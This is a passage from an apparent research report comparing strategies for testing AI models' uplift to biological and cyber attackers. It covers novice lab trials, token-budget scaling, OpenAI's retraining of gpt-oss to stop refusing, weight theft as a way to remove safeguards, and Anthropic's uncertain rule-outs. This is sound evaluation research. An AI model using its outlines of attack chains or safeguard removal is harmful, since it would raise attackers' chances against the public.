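Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and design tasks. Across the eight task sets, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%, and on one DNA design task it rose from 17% to 78%.

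The exception was a long virology task, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Models may have given no advantage here because they mainly help people find the method, and the researchers had already given every participant the scientific paper that described it. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

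#### In a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people do the physical work. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

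The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use models as well, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using models. The five tasks represented parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants worked with a common laboratory virus that carries a fluorescent marker.

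| Task | Success with internet only | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the one for growing cells comes closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference.

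The participants' conversations with the models suggest why some tasks went better than others. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can.

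An evaluator who wanted to know whether models help novices in biology could therefore get three different answers. The benefit is large for answering questions, probably moderate for growing cells and undetectable for assembling DNA. The two studies differed in their participants, scoring and time limits, but results also varied between the laboratory tasks, which the same people attempted.

#### How far to trust the laboratory result

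The trial cannot rule out a large effect, even for the models it used. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

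The experts were also wrong about which steps were hard. They thought growing cells would be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than they expected. An evaluator who ranked the steps by expert opinion alone might have spent the budget on the wrong test. Having a few people try the chain without a model before the evaluation window opens is safer.

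The results also show why the chance of success at each step has to be calculated given success at the earlier steps. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. Five people, or 6.6% of the group, did both, compared with the 2% or so expected if the two results were unrelated. The overlap was larger because someone who is good at one laboratory task tends to be good at others. Multiplying the average success rates for a mixed group would therefore make the attack look about three times harder than it was.

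### What this approach can miss

#### More attacks without better ones

A model may increase harm without making any step more likely to succeed, by letting attackers try more often. Suppose the expert with a 38% chance of success attacks ten times a year and so succeeds 3.8 times on average. If a model makes step 2 certain to succeed, the average rises to 4.75. If it instead automates enough routine work for the expert to attack 30 times a year, the average rises to 11.4. Testing only whether the model can do the expert's hardest step would miss this larger increase.

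The remedy is to record each attempt's duration and cost, as well as whether it succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring both time to completion and the ability to repeat a task across many targets. It is less clear how much scaling should cause concern. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers have not settled how to treat uplift spread across many novices, as opposed to uplift that lets one actor carry out a large attack. Until they do, an evaluator has to set a threshold for each scenario, such as the number of companies one person could attack in a week.

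#### Other routes to the same harm

An attacker who is stuck at one step may find a way around it. Suppose the novice can't write malware but could buy some, and an attack using bought malware has a 2% chance of success. A model that helps the novice find a seller and adapt the product might raise that to 20%. A test of whether the model can write malware would show no change, even though the novice had become much more dangerous.

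An evaluator can draw several routes and first test the steps they share, because an attacker can't avoid those by switching between those routes. It also helps to include a test that states only the goal and lets the participant or model choose the method. Such tests take longer, and a failure reveals less about what went wrong, so they work best as a check on a few narrower tests. Neither approach covers a route that nobody has thought of and no participant or model finds.

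#### Small gains that combine

Small gains at several steps multiply, as in the ransomware estimates. If a model raises each of the novice's three chances by 30%, the overall chance rises from 1% to 2.2%. That is a bigger improvement than making success at step 1 certain, but evaluators testing any one step might dismiss the gain there as minor.

The laboratory trial offers weak evidence of this pattern. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into smaller steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

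Liu and colleagues recommend designing tests that together cover the steps of one path to harm. The evaluator can then multiply the gains measured at each step and compare the product with a threshold set in advance. The uncertainty also multiplies, so if the true gain at each of three steps could be anywhere from 0.9-fold to 1.7-fold, the combined gain could be from 0.7-fold to 4.9-fold. If that range includes the threshold, the evaluator needs either more precise tests of each step or a test of the whole chain.

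#### Limits that move

Once the model has raised the novice's chance at step 2 to 0.5, step 3 becomes the limiting step, at 0.4. Making step 3 certain would now raise the overall chance from 10% to 25%. An evaluator who keeps repeating last year's test of step 2 would miss that change.

A step can quickly stop holding attackers back, because of better tools as well as better models. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. A person loaded the instructions and passed back any error messages, and all three experiments produced the correct DNA. For an attacker with such a robot, a lack of manual skill may no longer be the obstacle to assembling DNA.

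On a related design task, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% with software tools, while biologists averaged 33%. Participants in the laboratory trial also had access to Sonnet 4, but used it without those tools. Some of their difficulty with DNA may therefore have come from how they used the models, and a better interface could remove that difficulty without changing the models.

An evaluator can run inexpensive automated tests on every step for each new model and keep scarce expert hours for the step that currently limits the actor. The evaluator should revise the estimates whenever a test, a real incident or a new tool suggests that one of the chances has changed, and should have a test ready for the next limiting step. For the novice, that means preparing the test of step 3 while step 2 is still the bottleneck.

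## Testing first for the most capable attacker

Finding the step that limits an attacker takes a separate estimate for each actor profile. The worst-actor-first strategy tries to avoid that work by testing first for the most capable and best-resourced attacker. The argument for it has three parts:

1. The strongest attacker can get at least as much out of a model as any other attacker.
2. Evaluators can imitate that attacker.
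3. If the evaluators still fail, weaker attackers would fail too.

The last part of the argument depends on carry-over, which means using a test result for one actor profile to draw a conclusion about another. If the whole argument holds, a single failed attempt rules out a threat from all 12,500 of Zhang's profiles.

The most capable attacker is often not the one likely to cause the most harm. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that each of five state programs carries out a successful attack, and 0.01 points to the chance for each of 10,000 novices. The model would then add an expected 0.005 attacks a year from the states and one from the novices. Even if a state's attack did 100 times as much damage as a novice's, the novices would add twice as much expected harm. The reason to test for the state first is therefore that a failure in that test might show that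 less capable attackers would fail too, not that the state is the biggest threat.

### Does the strongest attacker get the most out of a model?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to work on eliciting abilities from a model no better than their own staff. They expect this to change once a model offers something new or makes large-scale automation cheap. This matters less for a rule-out than for estimates of harm, because a rule-out concerns what the attacker could do.

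Expertise seems to help. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, chemists with more expertise got more capability out of the model. Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that this is partly because users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

But the leading specialists may not make the strongest team. In another exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with general microbiologists beat all three pairs with plant-disease specialists. When the company repeated the exercise with five pairs and Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. With so few pairs,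 either result could be due to chance. All the biologists had doctorates, so the exercise compared two kinds of strong attacker and provides no evidence about novices.

### Why cheap tests understate rich attackers

Money, which buys more tokens, has a clearer effect, at least in cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which the institute and Irregular let models use far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

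AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points each time the tokens double. An attacker with $1 million can afford about ten more doublings than one with $1,000, because ten doublings multiply a budget by about 1,000. The gains can't continue forever, but a rich attacker could keep going far beyond a test that stops at 2 million tokens.

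A low token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures the length of cyber tasks by how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that the best models can complete tasks of about two hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so an evaluator who keeps last year's limit will probably underestimate each new model by more.

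In another study of simulated network attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the person running the model. Even 100 million tokens may be too few, because after testing Claude Mythos Preview with that many, AISI expected that more computing would have improved the results further.

Cheap tests understate what even poorly funded attackers can do. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, so an attacker with $1,000 could pay for about 100 runs. A richer attacker can run the model for longer, retry more often and attack more targets. Evaluators can afford tests at this limit too. At the same price per run, ten runs on each of 78 tasks, the number of cyber tasks in one of AISI's later comparisons, would cost about $7,800.

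Results carry over well from larger budgets to smaller ones. If the evaluator records how many tokens each success took, one set of long runs also shows what attackers with smaller budgets could have done. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If four of 100 runs succeed at $10 per run, each success costs $250, which an attacker in Zhang's lowest money tier could afford.

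These results may not apply to biology. On a benchmark of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, but laboratory work gives much slower feedback.

### Can evaluators imitate a state?

To rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match states, which have extensive resources and specialized expertise. The abilities of the best state programs are also classified, so evaluators don't know exactly what they are trying to imitate.

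Even without a state's resources, one team can get far more out of a model than another. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. When other researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. A state could make a similar improvement after the evaluators have finished.

Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safeguards and permission to train it further. They lose these advantages if an attacker obtains the weights, because the attacker can then remove the safeguards and train the model too. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. It did not think such states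 were prioritizing this. Even so, the attacker this strategy puts first is the one best able to remove evaluators' advantages.

An evaluator who can't imitate the strongest attacker can still rule out some weaker ones. Suppose a well-funded evaluation team has four weeks and matches an attacker who can alter model weights (S4), work independently in the harmful field (P4), act with a small informal group (C2), use restricted resources (I2), spend up to $10 million (F4) and take up to a month (T3). If extra resources never hurt an attacker, the team's failure rules out only the profiles that are no higher than its own on any attribute. There are 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 768 of these, or 6% of the total. Neither of Zhang's two examples is among them, because the radicalized researcher has more time than the evaluators and the criminal group has more infrastructure.

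### What a failure shows about weaker attackers

Results for the most capable attacker can carry over to weaker ones when the test measures what a model can do at all. If a well-equipped expert with the model almost always fails, a novice with the same model should almost always fail too. Results for uplift don't carry over, because an expert may gain nothing from a model either because it is useless or because the expert doesn't need it.

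The table shows invented success rates for a task that a novice completes 1% of the time without the model. It assumes that a novice with the model can do no better than an expert with it.

| Expert without the model | Expert with the model | Expert's uplift | Most the novice could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | None | 1 percentage point |
| 90% | 90% | None | 89 percentage points |
| 30% | 60% | 30 percentage points | 59 percentage points |

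An evaluator who knows only that an expert gained nothing from a model can't tell whether the model is useless or might let a novice perform as well as an expert. The second possibility is realistic, since a model can help an expert little at a step where it makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed. A report should therefore always include the expert's success rate with the model.

A positive result is also hard to apply to less capable attackers. A model that helps a state program's virologists choose between designs may be no use to someone who can't understand the answer, spot its mistakes or get into a laboratory. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, outside experts rated the plans they had developed with the model as largely feasible. Anthropic gave similar instructions to its own science fellows, and raters found the fellows' plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols.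 The comparison is rough because the outside experts were judging their own work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make copies of it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained the copies to stop refusing requests and to perform better in each field. They imitated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

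They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered versions had not reached the High level either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

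For biology, the High level concerns help for novices, so OpenAI was using a strong attacker to draw a conclusion about weak ones. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice probably has, which helps them estimate an upper limit on novice uplift. This is reasonable, but the limit is loose. The altered model beat the expert baseline on written questions about creating biological threats, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. No novices took part. The conclusion depends mostly on the comparison with o3, so it can be no more reliable than OpenAI's judgment of o3. That model was among those available when novices made large gains on computer-based biology tasks.

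The attempt may also have fallen short of the worst case. The training sets were small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They didn't retrain the other open models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

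Their estimate for repeated attempts shows why a score should be interpreted with a specific attacker in mind. They calculated that the model would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone trying to stay hidden on a company's live network probably could not.

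#### When developers can't take a model back

Testing first for the most capable attacker makes the most sense for open-weight models. As Zhang points out, a developer can't recall weights after releasing them. If it tested only for the most likely attacker and was wrong, it can't correct the mistake.

Open weights also let weaker attackers use what a stronger attacker has made. People have already published versions of open models that no longer refuse requests, so a novice can download one without knowing how to make it. In OpenAI's study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and an attacker with much less than a seven-figure budget could probably achieve some of that improvement.

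In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta assumed that a malicious user of its open-weight coding model would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test a maliciously retrained version. It released the weights after finding that the model generally performed no better than other open models. The assumption is probably true of most attackers, but a single expert could undermine it by retraining the model and sharing a copy. Meta says it intends to explore such retraining in future evaluations.

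Comparing a model only with others already available can also miss a gradual rise in danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

### Anthropic's uncertain rule-outs

In February 2026, Anthropic tried to rule out the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its hosted models, could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*System Card*, 2026). It judged that the model was below this threshold, but reported "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out". Zhang describes the outcome as an acknowledgment that the company could not confidently rule out such help.

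Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer support a rule-out, so Anthropic relied mainly on trials and red-teaming with experts. In one trial, people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would no longer have treated the trial as support for a rule-out if the average had been below 1.8. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, but they had four days instead of three. In another trial, biologists had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows, and those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it.

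A few days of work by people with doctorates is a poor approximation of a program with laboratories, a large staff and years to work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the attackers and the abilities they would need, partly because access to information was restricted. Barnett and Thiergart had described a similar problem in 2024.

After replacing state programs with expert-backed teams in the threshold, Anthropic had reworded it again by June, in what it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the newer threshold depends on whether a model could replace the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

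Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new threshold but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. That might have been enough to meet the threshold as worded in February, which counted substantially accelerating a state program's work.

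A few months later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold too, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that took expertise to catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with this conclusion based on the public evidence, but found that evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. One automated test limited the model to a million tokens, a fiftieth of AISI's token budget for cyber tasks.

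Anthropic's two thresholds show how a finding about one kind of attacker can fail to carry over to another. As a precaution, the company treats both Mythos models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, but it judges both to be below the threshold for well-resourced teams. Both conclusions can hold because a well-resourced team needs something much rarer than a novice does.

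Anthropic released the models despite the uncertainty. It added filters on advanced biology research for general users of Mythos 5's public version and planned to let vetted researchers use the full capabilities. It kept the expanded restrictions for Mythos 5.1. When a rule-out is this uncertain, evaluators may learn more by testing the safeguards than by repeating the capability test.

### What the strongest attacker's test leaves out

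Google DeepMind puts more weight on weaker attackers because it thinks low to medium resourced actors gain the most from models in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. If so, an evaluator who tests first for a state program starts where uplift is probably smaller. This may not hold in other fields, since SaferAI found no consistent advantage for either low-level or high-level attackers in its cyber estimates.

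A test of one elite team also misses harm from large numbers of low-skill attackers. The team can already adapt stolen code, so a model that lets thousands of less skilled people do it would look harmless in the test.

Testing the most capable attacker first can also miss attackers in the middle. If a simulated state program succeeds with the model's help, the evaluator still doesn't know whether a criminal group with $100,000 or a few people in a university laboratory would succeed. If the state program fails, the evaluator may be able to rule out many weaker attackers at once. The strategy is therefore most useful when the strongest attacker is likely to fail, which is becoming less likely as models improve.

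A demanding test also uses resources that could have gone to several others. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5 took 96 hours of biologists' time before anyone graded the plans. An evaluator with 100 expert hours would have only four left for grading and for tests of every other kind of attacker.

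## Comparing the three strategies on the same budget

Suppose the evaluator has 200 expert hours instead of 100 and can choose among six tests. The numbers in the table are invented. "Harm addressed" means the yearly harm, in arbitrary units, that the developer could expect to prevent by acting on the test's result.

| Test | Expert hours | Harm addressed | Harm per hour | Targets a bottleneck? |
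|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novice laboratory troubleshooting | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 2. Novice knowledge questions | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | No |
| 3. Lone graduate researcher's planning | 60 | 15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4. Criminal group's attack volume | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | No |
| 5. Expert team's novel design | 120 | 20 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 6. State program | 180 | 16 | 0.09 | No |

Tests 3 and 4 are for attackers like the two that Zhang profiles. All six tests together would take 440 hours and address 85 units of harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a half-finished test is worth nothing, that a result for one attacker gives no information about another, and, unrealistically, that every expert can work on every test.

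### Which tests each strategy picks

Taken literally, the risk-weighted strategy splits the 200 hours in proportion to harm. Test 4 would get about 42 hours, more than the 30 it needs, and every other test would get too few. Test 2 would fall short by about half an hour. The evaluator would finish only Test 4 and address 18 units.

Proportional splitting also isn't optimal in either of the two problems solved in *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009), in which a defender divides a limited resource among sites. Against chance events, the defender should concentrate on the sites where spending does the most good, but against an attacker who chooses where to strike, the defender should spread the resource to protect the most vulnerable sites.

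The evaluator therefore has to choose whole tests. One way is to rank them by harm per hour and work down the list, which gives tests 4, 2, 1 and 3. These address 49 units and leave 60 hours unused, because test 5 needs 120. A better way is to compare complete sets. Six tests form 64 possible sets, and a spreadsheet can check all 28 that fit into 200 hours. The best set has test 5 instead of test 3, uses all 200 hours and addresses 54 units.

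| Rule | Tests picked | Hours used | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by harm per hour | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 140 | 49 |
| Best risk-weighted set | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 200 | 54 |
| Bottleneck-first, largest harm first | 5, 3, then 2 | 190 | 39 |
| Worst-actor-first | 6, then 2 | 190 | 20 |

An evaluator who starts with bottlenecks picks tests 5 and 3, which take 180 hours. Tests 1 and 4 no longer fit, so the evaluator adds test 2, which uses part of the remaining time. An evaluator who starts with the worst actor uses 180 hours on the state program, and again only test 2 fits in the remaining time.

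Ranking doesn't find the best set here because tests come in fixed sizes. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) identifies another problem, which is that ranked lists ignore correlations between the benefits of different activities. For example, suppose the developer would respond to a bad result on either novice test by adding the same biology filter, which prevents 12 units of harm. Running both tests would then address 12 units instead of 16. The evaluator could drop test 2 from the best set and save ten hours while still addressing all 12 units, even though test 2 is second on the ranked list.

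### Why the risk-weighted strategy wins this comparison

The risk-weighted strategy chooses the set with the largest total harm addressed, and the comparison scores each set by the same total. It can't lose. With a different score, each of the other strategies can come out ahead:

| Strategy | All harm (out of 85) | Harm from bottleneck tests (out of 47) | Harm from the state program (out of 16) |
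|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted | 54 | 32 | 0 |
| Bottleneck-first | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| Worst-actor-first | 20 | 0 | 16 |

Total harm is still the most sensible of these scores if the estimates are good, because we test to prevent harm. The case for the other two strategies is that the estimates may not be good. Starting with bottlenecks relies more on knowing how attacks fail, and starting with the worst actor relies more on carry-over.

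The score for bottleneck-first also depends on details that a plan might not specify. If the evaluator ranks the bottleneck tests by harm per hour, tests 1 and 3 come first, test 5 no longer fits, and tests 4 and 2 bring the total to 49. Gekker and colleagues count skills that allow scaling as critical too, which would put test 4 on the priority list. Taking the largest harm first then selects tests 5, 4 and 1 and leaves time for test 2. Those four tests are the best risk-weighted set.

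Small differences in the totals mean little, because nobody has a reliable way to measure harm addressed. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office held about how much testing regulators can reasonably require. It concludes that weighing a test's informational value against its burden is still an open problem. One test may be more informative about some aspects of a risk and less so about others, so a single number leaves out part of the comparison. The paper compares three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and finds that each could provide something the other two could not provide at a lower burden.

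In the six-test example, the best set beats the ranked list by 5 units, entirely because it runs test 5 instead of test 3. If test 5 addressed fewer than 15 units instead of 20, the ranked list would win. SaferAI's human and simulated experts' estimates differed by far more than that, in places more than tenfold. The best set also uses the whole budget, so if every test took 10% longer than planned, it would need 220 hours and no longer fit, while the ranked list would need 154.

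### The closest published experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the three strategies on dangerous-capability tests, so any ranking of them depends on assumptions like the ones in this example.

The closest experiment concerns airline customer service. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, collected 824 attempts by an AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 70 tasks such as booking and canceling flights. They scored the severity of each failure from 1 (a failed lookup) to 5 (a mistake involving an irreversible action). They then replayed the recorded attempts to compare six ways of choosing which task to run next. The table shows the severity-weighted failure each method found, as a percentage of what an evaluator who knew all the results in advance could have found.

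| How the evaluator picks the next task | With 50 trials | With 700 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 24.9% | 81.2% |
| At random | 23.9% | 82.4% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate × severity | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 99.7% |

In Thompson sampling, the evaluator keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each task. Before each trial, a program draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the task's severity and runs the task with the highest product. A task with few trials has a wide range, so the draw is sometimes high and the program runs the task again. The version in the last row also uses features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment, to predict failures on untested tasks. These features helped only with budgets of up to 100 trials.

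The results are good evidence for using severity and early results when trials are scarce, but they are less informative about dangerous-capability tests. The scoring again favors methods that look for severe failures, and it counts a repeated failure each time. An evaluator who has seen a model complete a dangerous task once learns much less from seeing it again. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

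The experiment also counts trials on tasks that never fail as wasted. Fixed rotation spent 34% of its first 50 trials on such tasks, compared with 2.8% for the best method. But ruling out a dangerous capability depends on such trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task with few trials and no failures as safe, because it is still unexamined.

### If the state program matters more than expected

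The estimate for the state program is probably the least certain of the six, since the abilities of such programs are classified. If test 6 really addresses 80 units instead of 16, the three sets cover 54, 39 and 84 units. An evaluator who knew this in advance would include it in the risk weights and pick tests 6 and 2, so the two strategies would agree. The choice is difficult when the evaluator doesn't know which number is right.

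One way to choose between sets is to compare their regrets, meaning how far each falls short of the best set for the case that turns out to be true. The best set covers 54 if test 6 addresses 16, and 84 if it addresses 80.

| Strategy | Regret if test 6 addresses 16 | Regret if test 6 addresses 80 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted, using the original estimates | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bottleneck-first | 15 | 45 | 45 |
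| Worst-actor-first | 34 | 0 | 34 |

The minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the original risk-weighted set. An evaluator willing to use probabilities can compare average coverage instead, in which case worst-actor-first is better if the higher number has more than about a 53% chance (34/64) of being right.

Minimax regret is attractive when experts can't agree on such a probability, but Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that the choice of cases can be just as arbitrary as the choice of a probability. Adding a third case here, in which test 6 addresses 48, changes nothing. But raising the highest case from 80 to 90 increases the risk-weighted set's largest regret from 30 to 40, so the rule picks worst-actor-first, even if everyone thinks 90 is very unlikely.

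Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved a general version of this for decisions about a single quantity, such as how much electricity capacity Britain should buy. If costs are convex, two extreme cases determine the answer, and the others don't affect it unless they become more extreme. An evaluator using the rule should therefore mostly discuss whether those two cases are reasonable.

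The result can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Suppose someone proposes a more elaborate test of the state program that takes all 200 hours. It addresses 10 units in the original case and 90 in the second, where test 6 still addresses 80. Its largest regret is 44, so the rule rejects it. But adding it as an option raises the best possible result in the second case to 90, which increases the risk-weighted set's regret there to 36. Worst-actor-first still has a largest regret of 34, so the rule now selects it. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for projects could use this property to game a decision, and a team that wants money for state-level testing could do the same.

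They suggest a compromise in which planners make only the probability judgments they can defend. For example, suppose the evaluator is confident only that the original estimate is at least as likely to be right as the highest case, 90. The risk-weighted set's average regret is then at most 20, half of 40, while that of worst-actor-first could be as high as 34, so this one modest judgment is enough to reverse the choice.

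Finding out which number is right may be better still. If ten hours of threat modeling could settle whether test 6 addresses 16 or 80, the evaluator would have 190 hours left. That is enough to run tests 1, 4 and 5, which cover 50, if the number is 16, or tests 6 and 2, which cover 84, if it is 80. The largest regret would fall from 30 to 4.

### If one result clears several attackers

The totals so far ignore carry-over, the main argument for starting with the strongest attacker. Suppose a negative result on test 6 also clears the lone researcher and the expert team, so the evaluator can skip tests 3 and 5. With the original estimates, worst-actor-first then covers 16 + 4 + 15 + 20 = 55, one unit more than the risk-weighted set.

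Worst-actor-first has this advantage only if the result is negative. If the simulated state program succeeds with the model's help, the evaluator has covered only 20 units and has ten hours left. The strategy covers an average of 20 + 35p units, where p is the probability of a negative result, so p must be above 97% for the average to beat 54. An evaluator who is already that sure of the result has little reason to spend 180 hours on the test.

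The comparison should also allow carry-over for the other strategies. If failure by a state program clears the lone researcher, failure by an expert team probably does too, unless the researcher has an advantage the team lacks, such as more time. A negative result on test 5 would then raise the risk-weighted set from 54 to 69, above 55. In this example, carry-over favors worst-actor-first only if the state program's failure clears weaker attackers and no other attacker's failure does.

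### If few restricted tests are possible

Suppose tests 1, 5 and 6 are restricted, and the secure environment is free long enough for only one of them. The best risk-weighted set includes both 1 and 5, so the evaluator has to replace it. The best remaining set is the ranked list from before (1, 2, 3 and 4), which covers 49. The other two strategies each use only one restricted test, so they still cover 39 and 20.

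The order of the three totals is the same, but minimax regret now favors worst-actor-first over the risk-weighted set. If test 6 might address 80, the risk-weighted set's largest regret is now 35 (84 − 49), while worst-actor-first's falls to 29 (49 − 20). The shortage of secure days has made the state-program test look better, without any new information about states.

More expert hours could make up for the missing secure days. With 220 hours, the evaluator could run tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, which include only one restricted test and cover 57. No set covers more in that time, even without the limit.

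If the secure environment closes completely, only tests 2, 3 and 4 remain. Together they take 100 hours, half of the expert hours available, so all three strategies lead to the same plan: run all three tests and cover 37 units. The evaluator then gains more from restoring secure capacity than from choosing between the strategies.

### What each strategy misses

The last column of the table gives a correction that works in this example, with the original harm estimates and no limit on restricted tests.

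| Strategy | Tests it skips here | What it tends to miss | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted | 3 and 6 | Attackers with no track record, and scenarios that nobody put on the list | Check the least certain estimate before choosing; ten hours on test 6 would cost 4 units |
| Bottleneck-first | 1, 4 and 6 | More frequent attacks, ways around the bottleneck, small gains at several steps, and bottlenecks that have moved | Count skills that allow scaling as critical, which adds test 4 and raises coverage from 39 to 54 |
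| Worst-actor-first | 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Help for novices and mid-level attackers, and harm from large numbers of them | Start with the expert team instead of the state program, then add tests 4, 1 and 2, which raises coverage from 20 to 54 |

Correcting the last two strategies leads to the best risk-weighted set. This is partly a result of the scoring, but it also shows that the strategies are more similar than their names suggest. One large test accounts for most of the difference between them.

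### What mixed rules cost

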